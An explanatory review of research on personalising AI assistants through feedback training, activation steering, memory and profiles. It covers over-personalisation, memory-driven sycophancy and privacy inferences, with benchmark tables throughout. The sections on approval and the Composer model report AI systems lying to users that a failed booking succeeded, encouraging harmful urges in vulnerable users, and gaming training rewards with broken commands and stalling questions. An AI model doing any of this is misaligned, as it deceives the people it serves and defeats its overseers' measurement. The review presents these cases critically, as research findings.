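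Jin and colleagues found that raw feedback was of little use until they filtered it. Unfiltered rewrites improved the score by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points after reward models removed the poor examples. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. The training doesn't have to be repeated for new users, who only need enough history for a description.

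### Steering a model with fixed weights

*UPSHIFT* changes neither the weights nor the prompt. It works on the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers. For each past conversation, the program records the average activations for the first answer, *h*₀, and for the last answer after the user's feedback, *h*₁. It then averages the differences over all *S* conversations:

*v* = (1/*S*) × Σ (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

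When the user makes a new request, the program adds α*v* to the activations at one layer of the model, where α sets the strength.

If activations had only two numbers, three of Ines's conversations might produce the differences (−2, 3), (−2, −1) and (−2, −2), which average to (−2, 0). The second number changed for a different reason each time and cancelled out, while the first reflects something she asked for in every conversation, perhaps brevity. But a single direction, like a single list of reward-model weights, can't represent a preference's scope, so requests for more detail about contracts would partly cancel her requests for brevity.

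The main test had 40 simulated users, each with 60 conversations of four rounds. Each user was based on a LinkedIn profile, which lists jobs and education but no preferences about answers, so the language model playing the user had to invent them. On new topics, a judge with access to the profile compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The best setting raised the rating of an 8-billion-parameter model from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

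A smaller test compared five users' own directions with directions from other users. On the same model, the user's own direction led by only 32 to 72 points, which means it won about 55% to 60% of comparisons. So the method picks up something personal, but much of the improvement may come from changes that most of these users liked. Reversing a user's direction made answers clearly worse, so the effect depends on which way the method pushes the model.

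### What each method costs and how to undo it

| Method | Data in the tests | Needed for each user | How to undo it | What a user could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation from replies | 50 to 200 interactions | A separate set of weights and repeated training | Restore an earlier copy or train the other way | The signals for each reply, if the developer logs them |
| OpenClaw-RL | About 15 sessions | The same, plus a judge model | The same | Votes and hints, if logged |
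| Human-interaction training | 1,268 people's conversations in one test | A written description | Edit or delete the description | The description |
| UPSHIFT | 60 conversations | One stored list of numbers | Set α to zero | Very little |

The data figures for the first two methods and UPSHIFT come from simulated users. The separate weights could be an adapter, a small add-on to a shared model that takes far less storage than a full copy. But someone still has to train it and check that the model hasn't become worse at anything else.

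UPSHIFT is the easiest to switch off entirely, but like the first two methods, it has no simple way to remove one preference and keep the rest. Its direction works only with the exact version of the model it came from, so an update may require recomputing it from old conversations. UPSHIFT also needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide.

Changed weights are hard to inspect, so Ines cannot easily find out why her assistant no longer greets clients. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of training on raw conversations. Its system, HypReflect, first writes hypotheses about the user with confidence scores from 1 to 5. It reconsiders several sets of hypotheses together as evidence arrives, because updating a single running list let early errors spread. The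 hypotheses are in the model's prompt both when it first answers and when it rescores that answer after the user's next message.

Across three models and three benchmarks, none with live users, HypReflect beat self-distillation from raw history in eight of nine cases, by 0.2 to 4.4 points. So the readable hypotheses don't seem to reduce performance. But they don't replace training. In a test of predicting which flights users would choose, putting hypotheses in the prompt raised one model's accuracy from 40.3% to 42.0%, and adding training raised it to 74.0%. Deleting a hypothesis might therefore leave much of the learned behaviour in place.

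### When approval becomes the target

All these methods assume that an answer the user responds to well is a better answer. That is fairly safe when the question is whether to use bullet points, but riskier when Ines asks whether her fee proposal is realistic, because she may respond best to being told that it is.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

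A change in weighting can have this effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer to Ines scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward and quality the rest, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.88 to 0.66. If approval makes up 50%, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.70. The switch happens when approval makes up about 44% of the reward.

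OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the sycophancy. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Since the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

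In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to isolate the effect of approval. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

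In another setting, users told the model about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Of these users, 98% approved of sound advice and 2% approved of encouragement to act on the urges. Background descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving the others sound advice. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval this way, so training mostly on users who approved of sound advice didn't protect the rest. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

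Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed the change, because they didn't contain the cues that set it off. The remedies worked only in part:

- Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data. It did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the tests.
- They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this ended the lies, but the model began talking users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

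No real users took part, and the researchers had decided in advance which users would reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training will do if such users exist, but not how many there are.

### Evidence since then

Companies now train models directly on real users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts them into rewards, updates and tests the model, and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and required more data than any one person could supply. Jackson and colleagues note that the signal is noisy and needs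 large batches.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. The system originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

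Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done. That makes sense for code, which either runs or doesn't, but it is less reassuring for advice, since a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to report it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) supports this worry, finding that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did and that people preferred the sycophantic answers.

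Most sycophancy may not begin with preference training, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate sample answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But these models learned from prepared sets of comparisons between answers, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from live ratings like those OpenAI added.

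It also matters whose approval a developer collects. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human choices between AI responses. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the winning response agreed with the user more than the loser did in 28.4% of cases and less in 19.8%, a margin of 8.6 points. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim, so those annotators slightly favoured responses that agreed less. (The largest increase in sycophancy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured came from putting user profiles in the prompt.)

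A model that learns from one person lacks this variety. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to get worse when each user has a separate adapter, though they didn't test it. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their signal can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the user's reply. One of their simulated users disliked filler praise such as "Good question", and the model learned to leave it out. The same procedure would presumably teach it to add praise for a user who responded well to compliments.

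## Deciding when a known preference should affect an answer

Suppose an assistant has learned that Ines likes heavy metal and very short emails. She asks it for music to play at the opening of a client's house, and for a letter of condolence to a colleague. She still has both preferences, but applying them here would spoil the results.

Over-personalisation means applying a known preference where it is irrelevant or unwelcome. Google's example of an Australian holiday planned around coffee shops is a mild case. In a more embarrassing example from *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a hotel recommendation mentions the user's past interest in cosmetic facial surgery. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user who refuses to see tribute acts and asks where to take their parents for an anniversary. The assistant recommends the "original" branch of a restaurant and compares this to the user's refusal to see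 tribute acts.

Misapplying a preference can do more harm than missing one, which usually just makes an answer less helpful. A misapplied preference can expose private or inappropriate material to someone else. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on messages to third parties and found that those that followed preferences more closely also misapplied them more often.

The assistant must also decide how much weight to give a preference. Another user in *PersEvalBench* urgently needs a dermatologist and can only manage private one-to-one appointments because of severe social anxiety. She once added that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". An assistant that starts by filtering out male dermatologists is treating a mild preference as a requirement.

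### Ignore, support or dominate

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark built around three possible decisions: ignore a preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate, meaning the answer must follow it. In the paper's opening example, a user who likes strongly rhythmic music asks for something to help them sleep.

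The researchers wrote 20 everyday scenarios, which GPT-4.1 expanded to 100 and turned into short requests. For each request, the model then worked backwards from a decision to invent a preference that fitted it. This produced 8,255 pairs, and after people had checked more than 1,000 of them, 953 became the test set. The table shows how often people and models chose the right decision for a single preference:

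| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models rarely ignored a preference, even though the prompt told them to judge whether each one applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but the smallest model had the lowest score for "ignore", so the table doesn't show a clear trend. Newer models have since replaced all four.

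When a request came with three to eight preferences, people got every decision right 73% of the time and the models 2% to 6%. The gap is this large mostly because a single wrong decision makes the whole request count as wrong. A model that gets about half of its decisions right will get all five right about 3% of the time when there are five preferences, while people, who got about 93% of decisions right, would do so about 70% of the time.

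Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers why the user phrased the request as they did:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The user's stored taste makes "wants rhythmic music" a plausible intent, so the last term is high. But someone who wanted that would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping, so the middle term is low. The program uses rankings instead of calculating these probabilities. For each intent, a model writes the request that a user with that intent would probably have made, then ranks the intents by how close these requests are to the real one. It also ranks the intents by how plausible they are given the memory, and picks the one with the lowest sum of ranks.

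RP-Reasoner needs no training. Feng and colleagues report that it resolved about 80% of the bad cases from a large commercial assistant. However, the model already got every decision right in 48% of those cases with a plain prompt, compared with 73% with RP-Reasoner and 13% with a prompt that reminded it to check each memory.

### When memory intrudes on unrelated questions

RPEval supplies the preferences directly, while *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whole memory systems, using artificial long-running dialogues from 20 speakers. Language models wrote 1,700 questions based on these dialogues, and human reviewers checked them.

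About a quarter of the questions test for irrelevance. A user who often talks about cooking, for example, asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Another quarter test for sycophancy by including a false fact, a memory of something that never happened, or a moral dispute in which the user wants support. The rest test for repetition, with several different questions about one interest. The repetition score is

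*S* = 1 − average similarity between the answers

If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, *S* is 0.3, and a higher score means more variety.

Adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system. With GPT-4o mini, adding Mem0 cut the score on completely unrelated questions from 99.9 to 48.2 out of 100. The model was bound to score almost perfectly without memory because it had no personal details to insert. The drop shows how often a model with memory inserts such details where they don't belong, but it doesn't mean users would be better off without memory.

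Two things seem to contribute. The memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention per token as the question. (Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and it only hints at what caused an answer.)

Hu and colleagues then tried five ways of filtering or condensing the notes before the model answered. The most effective method raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but lowered scores on a test of recalling facts about the user by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

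### Deciding and answering at the same time

A model may over-personalise because it can't detect that a preference doesn't apply, because it detects this but decides wrongly, or because it decides correctly but doesn't follow its decision. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) separated these explanations by giving four open-weight models the same cases under different instructions. The cases came from BenchPreS and RPEval, so no real users took part.

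When the models only had to label each preference "apply" or "suppress", they did well. On BenchPreS, Gemma 4 31B labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences correctly. When it only had to write the answer, it used nearly all of them. The table shows how strongly unsuitable preferences appeared in the answers, from 1 (not at all) to 10, according to GPT-5.4:

| Model, on BenchPreS | Answer only | Label, then answer | Label in a separate call |
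|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

In the middle column, the model produced its labels and its answer in one response, and having to answer changed the labels. The smallest model correctly suppressed 84% of unsuitable preferences when labelling was its only task, but only 19% when it also had to answer. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, wrong labels that the model followed outnumbered correct labels that it ignored.

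The models hadn't lost the relevant information. A simple classifier could still tell from their activations, while they were preparing to answer, whether each preference applied. To find out what had changed, Jang and colleagues read a score from the probabilities the model gave to the two labels:

*s* = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

Suppose a model gives "apply" a probability of 0.20, so that *s* is −1.39 and it suppresses the preference. For the 14-billion-parameter model on BenchPreS, an instruction to write an answer afterwards raised *s* by 2.44 on average, which would bring *s* to 1.05 and the probability to 0.74 in this example. Scores rose for suitable and unsuitable preferences alike, so the instruction in effect moved the model's threshold, and the model could still rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before. When the second task was just to write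 "Task completed.", the scores hardly changed.

To correct this bias, Jang and colleagues measured the average shift on a fifth of the cases (78 requests for BenchPreS) and subtracted it from *s* before the model chose a label. On the remaining BenchPreS cases, the smallest model's success at suppressing unsuitable preferences rose from 15% to 71%. The correction requires no data from the individual user, but it does require access to the model's probabilities. It had less effect on answers where the bias had been small. On RPEval's stated preferences, the leakage scores fell by about 0.3 to 0.4 points for three models and not at all for Gemma.

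Deciding in a separate call whether a preference should affect the answer worked better on BenchPreS (last column). It helped less on RPEval when the preferences were hidden in past conversations, and scores stayed between 4.9 and 6.2.

The title's diagnosis fits the smaller models best. Gemma's leakage fell from 9.44 to 1.83 when it had to state a decision, even in the same response. In ordinary use, it may be skipping the decision rather than getting it wrong. Longer reasoning didn't solve this. A version of Gemma with reasoning switched on still scored 9.57 when it only had to answer.

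### What a profile costs

An unwanted mention of a hobby is easy to see. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, also measured costs that a user would be unlikely to notice. They gave 13 models no personal information, a profile, retrieved memories, or both. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, health and preferences, and came from Reddit posts or a generator. The table shows scores without and with a profile for some of the models, where 100 is best:

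| Model | Avoiding irrelevant details | Including useful options | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86.3 | 87.4 → 34.2 | 76.2 → 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 26.5 | 86.2 → 40.1 | 49.0 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 → 10.7 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 55.1 → 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 → 60.0 | 77.8 → 50.4 | 100 → 46.5 |

In one study, researchers collected about 20 possible answers to each of 100 requests for advice and marked which would be useful to each of 50 invented people. When models were given a person's profile, they left out more than half of the useful answers in most cases. What they left out varied with attributes such as the person's gender, age and physical health, and sometimes followed stereotypes. Adding a profile also lowered accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge questions by up to 4.3 percentage points.

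Leaving out options isn't always a fault, since a user may want three good suggestions rather than 20. The sycophancy scores need similar caution. A judge measured how much closer each personalised answer was to the user's preferences than a general answer. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers reversed too. That is worrying for factual questions, but personalisation is supposed to change answers about matters of taste.

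Having the model first consider whether it needed the personal information reduced irrelevant details, but did less to fix problems that are harder to see, such as missing options. With both a profile and memories, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. Its score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, compared with 83.0 when it had no personal information. The profile still seemed to influence what the model recommended, even though the model had stopped mentioning it.

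### Real users' histories and sycophancy

The rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 involved a change in training, but a model can also become more agreeable without retraining when it receives information about a user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using conversations from 38 American students. The students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each.

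The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile written from those conversations. The last two columns show the change in percentage points:

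| Model | Sycophantic with no context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

A short profile affected three of the models much more than the conversations it was based on. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information. The wording of these instructions can vary widely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one prompt to use memories "where relevant" and another to look for connections to the user even in factual questions.

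Even long artificial conversations containing nothing about the user raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama's results are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations after the model responded with nonsense.

Jain and colleagues also had the students rate explanations of political topics from two models. Context alone didn't bring the explanations significantly closer to a student's views. They moved closer only when the model could infer those views accurately, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

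### How notes lose the other side of a conversation

Suppose Ines says it is fine to bill a client for a few hours she didn't work. The assistant objects, and she changes the subject. If the memory system saves only "Ines thinks rounding up hours is fine", the assistant will have no record of its objection the next time she asks about an invoice.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST from exchanges like this. They took 598 questions on science, medicine and morality, and had language models simulate an earlier conversation in which the user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked the original question. Sycophancy here means the share of questions the model had answered correctly without context but now answered in line with the user's mistake. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

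| What the model received | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues kept the prompt the same and replaced the conversation with the extracted notes. With a minimal prompt, this raised sycophancy on the moral questions from 12.6% to 27.7%. Changing the wording to present the full conversation as memory also raised sycophancy, from 12.6% to 21.4%.

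The notes could lose the assistant's criticism of a user's mistake. With Mem0, sycophancy on the moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the mistake in the earlier conversation and 42.1% when it had criticised it. With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant says, criticism reduced sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7%. Mem0's figure fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction. When the user had been right, the notes often led a mistaken model to the correct answer.

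The researchers tried three changes to Mem0:

| Version | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes from both sides of the conversation | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| A summary instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, although sycophancy was still about twice as high as with the full conversation. Neither of the two best versions is ready for everyday use. The researchers labelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would read them, and as a result some notes presented the mistake and its correction as one confused opinion. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, which would become a problem over months of use.

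The effect may also be smaller for matters of fact than for moral questions. On the moral questions, the simulated user expressed a principle that would justify the wrong choice, and a model could mistake this for a value it should respect. On science and medicine, sycophancy with GPT-5.2 stayed below 4%.

### Advisers and debating partners

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish how warm a model's answers are from how readily the model disagrees. They gave nine models a randomly chosen description of an invented user, covering demographics and personality, but no instruction to use it. A language model then compared each answer with one written without the description. A result of 50% means the description made no difference.

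When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. The models therefore became warmer and challenged users more. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, they became warmer without blaming the user any more or less.

In debates, by contrast, when a user agreed or disagreed strongly with the model's argument, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. In a check with one model, a description containing only demographics had a similar effect, while neutral text had none.

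Kelley and Riedl tested one model in ten-round debates with a simulated user. Giving the model a description of the user didn't make it change sides significantly more often. The model did change sides significantly more often when the user also argued from personal experience, but those arguments may simply have been more persuasive, so this is weaker evidence that knowing about a user makes a model give way.

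The results on moral dilemmas seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who used similar Reddit posts and found large increases in sycophancy. Only Jain and colleagues' memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of the difference. Their profiles also described real people's conversations, whereas Kelley and Riedl drew personality traits at random.

### The right profile or any profile

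If receiving any profile makes a model more agreeable, an inaccurate profile should have the same effect as an accurate one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 14 models and 3,298 messages written for particular simulated users. Each message contained a claim that might need correcting. The researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, so models weren't penalized for accepting valid claims.

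Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Using someone else's profile made almost no difference.

The effect of conversations depended less on which user they came from. About 32,000 tokens of personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when it came from a different simulated user. The same amount of science, mathematics and coding material lowered it by 1.45 points. Placing that material between the correct profile and the message reduced the profile's total effect to 2.42 points.

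So a matching profile matters most, but other personal material can have a smaller effect. The test may exaggerate the importance of a match, because the researchers wrote each message to tempt a model that knew about that user. A keen gardener's profile, for example, is barely relevant to a claim about somebody else's marriage. Kelley and Riedl's random descriptions did change how models replied, but their study measured openness in a debate rather than acceptance of a doubtful claim.

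### How general the effect is

These experiments support the claim that personalisation makes many models more sycophantic, because the researchers changed the personal information and kept the question the same. The effect doesn't extend to every assistant. GPT 5.1 showed no significant increase in sycophancy with real users' histories, and Claude 4.6 Opus barely changed even with a profile chosen to match the message.

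Several experiments also changed something besides the assistant's knowledge of the user. For example, some added an instruction to personalise or dropped the assistant's objections from the record. A developer can personalise an assistant without doing either. None of the experiments followed people asking their own assistants about their own decisions, so the size of the effect in everyday use is unknown.

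Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting a profile when a task calls for correction or disagreement. If Ines asks whether her fee proposal is realistic, the assistant needs her past fees and the size of the job, but not the note that she responds well to encouragement.

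## What private messages let an assistant or an outsider infer

Withholding a note about Ines keeps it out of one answer, but the assistant can often infer the same fact again from her messages. Her mailbox contains evidence about her health, money and family, much of it in emails about other subjects.

An assistant that reads Ines's private messages can cause three kinds of harm. It can infer something she never disclosed, reveal that inference to someone else, such as a client or a hotel, or act on an inference that is false. Better models should make fewer false inferences, but they will also make more true inferences about things she would rather keep private.

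### How ordinary details combine

Suppose Ines can't eat gluten because she has coeliac disease, and she has told nobody at work. She asks a caterer which dishes contain flour, tells a builder she will bring her own lunch to the site, and turns down a client's invitation to a brewery. Each message has many other possible explanations.

Under Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times likelier the clue is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 99, and each clue is six times as likely to come from someone who has it as from someone who doesn't. The odds rise to 6 to 99 after one clue, 36 to 99 after two and 216 to 99 after three, which are probabilities of about 6%, 27% and 69%.

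The caterer, the builder and the client each see one clue, so none of them gets past 6%, but the assistant sees all three. The word "coeliac" never appears in the mailbox, so a filter that deletes it would not help. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, identifies the two least-protected risks as leaks from combining data and leaks from inferences across sessions. Of the safeguards it covers, only information-flow control, which restricts where data can travel within a system, addresses both.

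The calculation assumes the clues are independent. If Ines avoids wheat by choice, that one habit explains all three messages, and 69% is far too high. An assistant that then tells a hotel she has a medical condition passes on false information about her health.

### From public posts to private conversations

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that language models can make such inferences cheaply. In one of its examples, someone complains about a junction where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

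The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and labelled them for eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

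The researchers inferred the labels from the Reddit users' profiles without asking the users whether they were right, and the test included only labels the researchers felt at least quite certain about. The score therefore shows that GPT-4 could interpret a profile nearly as well as a careful person with a search engine, but not how often it was right about the users.

Removing explicit details gave limited protection. After a commercial tool blanked out places, names, dates and ages, GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from 86% to 55%. Staab and colleagues also built a chatbot that seemed friendly but steered conversations towards a person's age, sex and home. With simulated users told not to reveal these facts, it guessed them correctly 59.2% of the time.

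More recent work has examined private conversations, though often simulated ones. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about their mental health, with instructions to treat personal information as private by default. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, from occupation to severity of depression. It found evidence for about nine per conversation, and its first guess about these was right 76.5% of the time, so one conversation exposed about a third of a profile.

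Real counselling transcripts gave evidence for about as many attributes as the simulated conversations, but not the same ones. The severity of a person's depression was apparent in 86% of the simulated conversations but only 27% of the real ones, while their sex was apparent in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. The simulation probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about personal details such as their sex.

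Some studies have asked real users to judge inferences from their own private data. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, did this with ChatGPT histories, and two studies from earlier in this account did it with email and phone data:

| Study | What the model read | Who or what determined accuracy | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Real public posts | The researchers' own reading | 85.5% |
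| Wang, Keedy and colleagues | Simulated private chats | The assigned profiles | 76.5% |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Real private email | 18 users | 76% |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Real ChatGPT histories | 18 users | 77.2% |
| Radway and colleagues | Real calendars, contacts, locations and photos | 465 users | 48.8% |

The figures can't be ranked against each other because the studies tested different kinds of inference. Many of the inferences from email and ChatGPT histories weren't sensitive. The phone study, which tested sensitive inferences, had the lowest score, but its models were older and had little text to read. None of the five studies shows how accurately a current model could infer a health condition from a real mailbox.

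### Passing symptoms in lasting notes

An inference can do more damage once a memory system stores it. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. A language model found personal health information in about 21% of the 179,057 conversations.

The histories also included 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users. Only 4.6% of the notes followed a message asking it to remember something, though the researchers may have missed some indirect requests because they searched for phrases such as "remember this" in four languages. Some notes described a temporary complaint as ongoing, such as a cough and an evening fever. If such a note remains after the user recovers, the assistant may keep treating them as sick. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) also gives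 an example of a note about a user's state of mind, which recorded a fear of failure in career decisions.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory amplifies the privacy risk. Their model rated 3.6% of both the conversations and the notes as high or extreme risk, so their counts don't show that memory selects the most sensitive material. A better reason for concern is that a note is short, easy to find and available in later conversations, while the original remark is buried among hundreds of chats. The notes predate ChatGPT's new memory system of June 2026, so the proportions may have changed.

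### Clues in messages that an assistant writes

Ines may be happy for her assistant to know about her coeliac disease as long as her clients don't find out. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, a benchmark from October 2026, tested whether assistants give away such facts when they write on a user's behalf. The test works as follows:

1. The assistant receives 27 everyday facts about an invented person, such as their job, hobbies and schedule.
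2. The researchers add three records that point to one sensitive attribute, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress.
3. A routine message arrives, for example about a conference hotel or a company dinner, and the assistant drafts a reply.
4. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, sees only the reply and makes up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes.

The researchers scored only cases in which the assistant could do the job properly without the sensitive records. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The assistant never mentions diabetes in its reply, but a travel coordinator could easily guess that the user has it.

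The second model might also guess correctly by luck, or from the everyday facts. The researchers therefore repeated each case without the sensitive records and subtracted the result:

leakage = share guessed with the records − share guessed without them

If the model identifies the attribute in 40 of 100 cases with the records and in 4 without them, leakage is 36%. The assistant wrote five replies in each case, and one revealing reply was enough to count. The table shows how often a reply named the attribute outright, and the leakage when only the first guess counted:

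| Assistant | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy prompt was an instruction to the assistant to include only the personal details that the recipient needed. With this prompt, most models almost never named the attribute, and they still met the task's requirements at least 90% of the time. But plenty of clues remained, and leakage with three guesses ranged from 16.2% to 37.4%.

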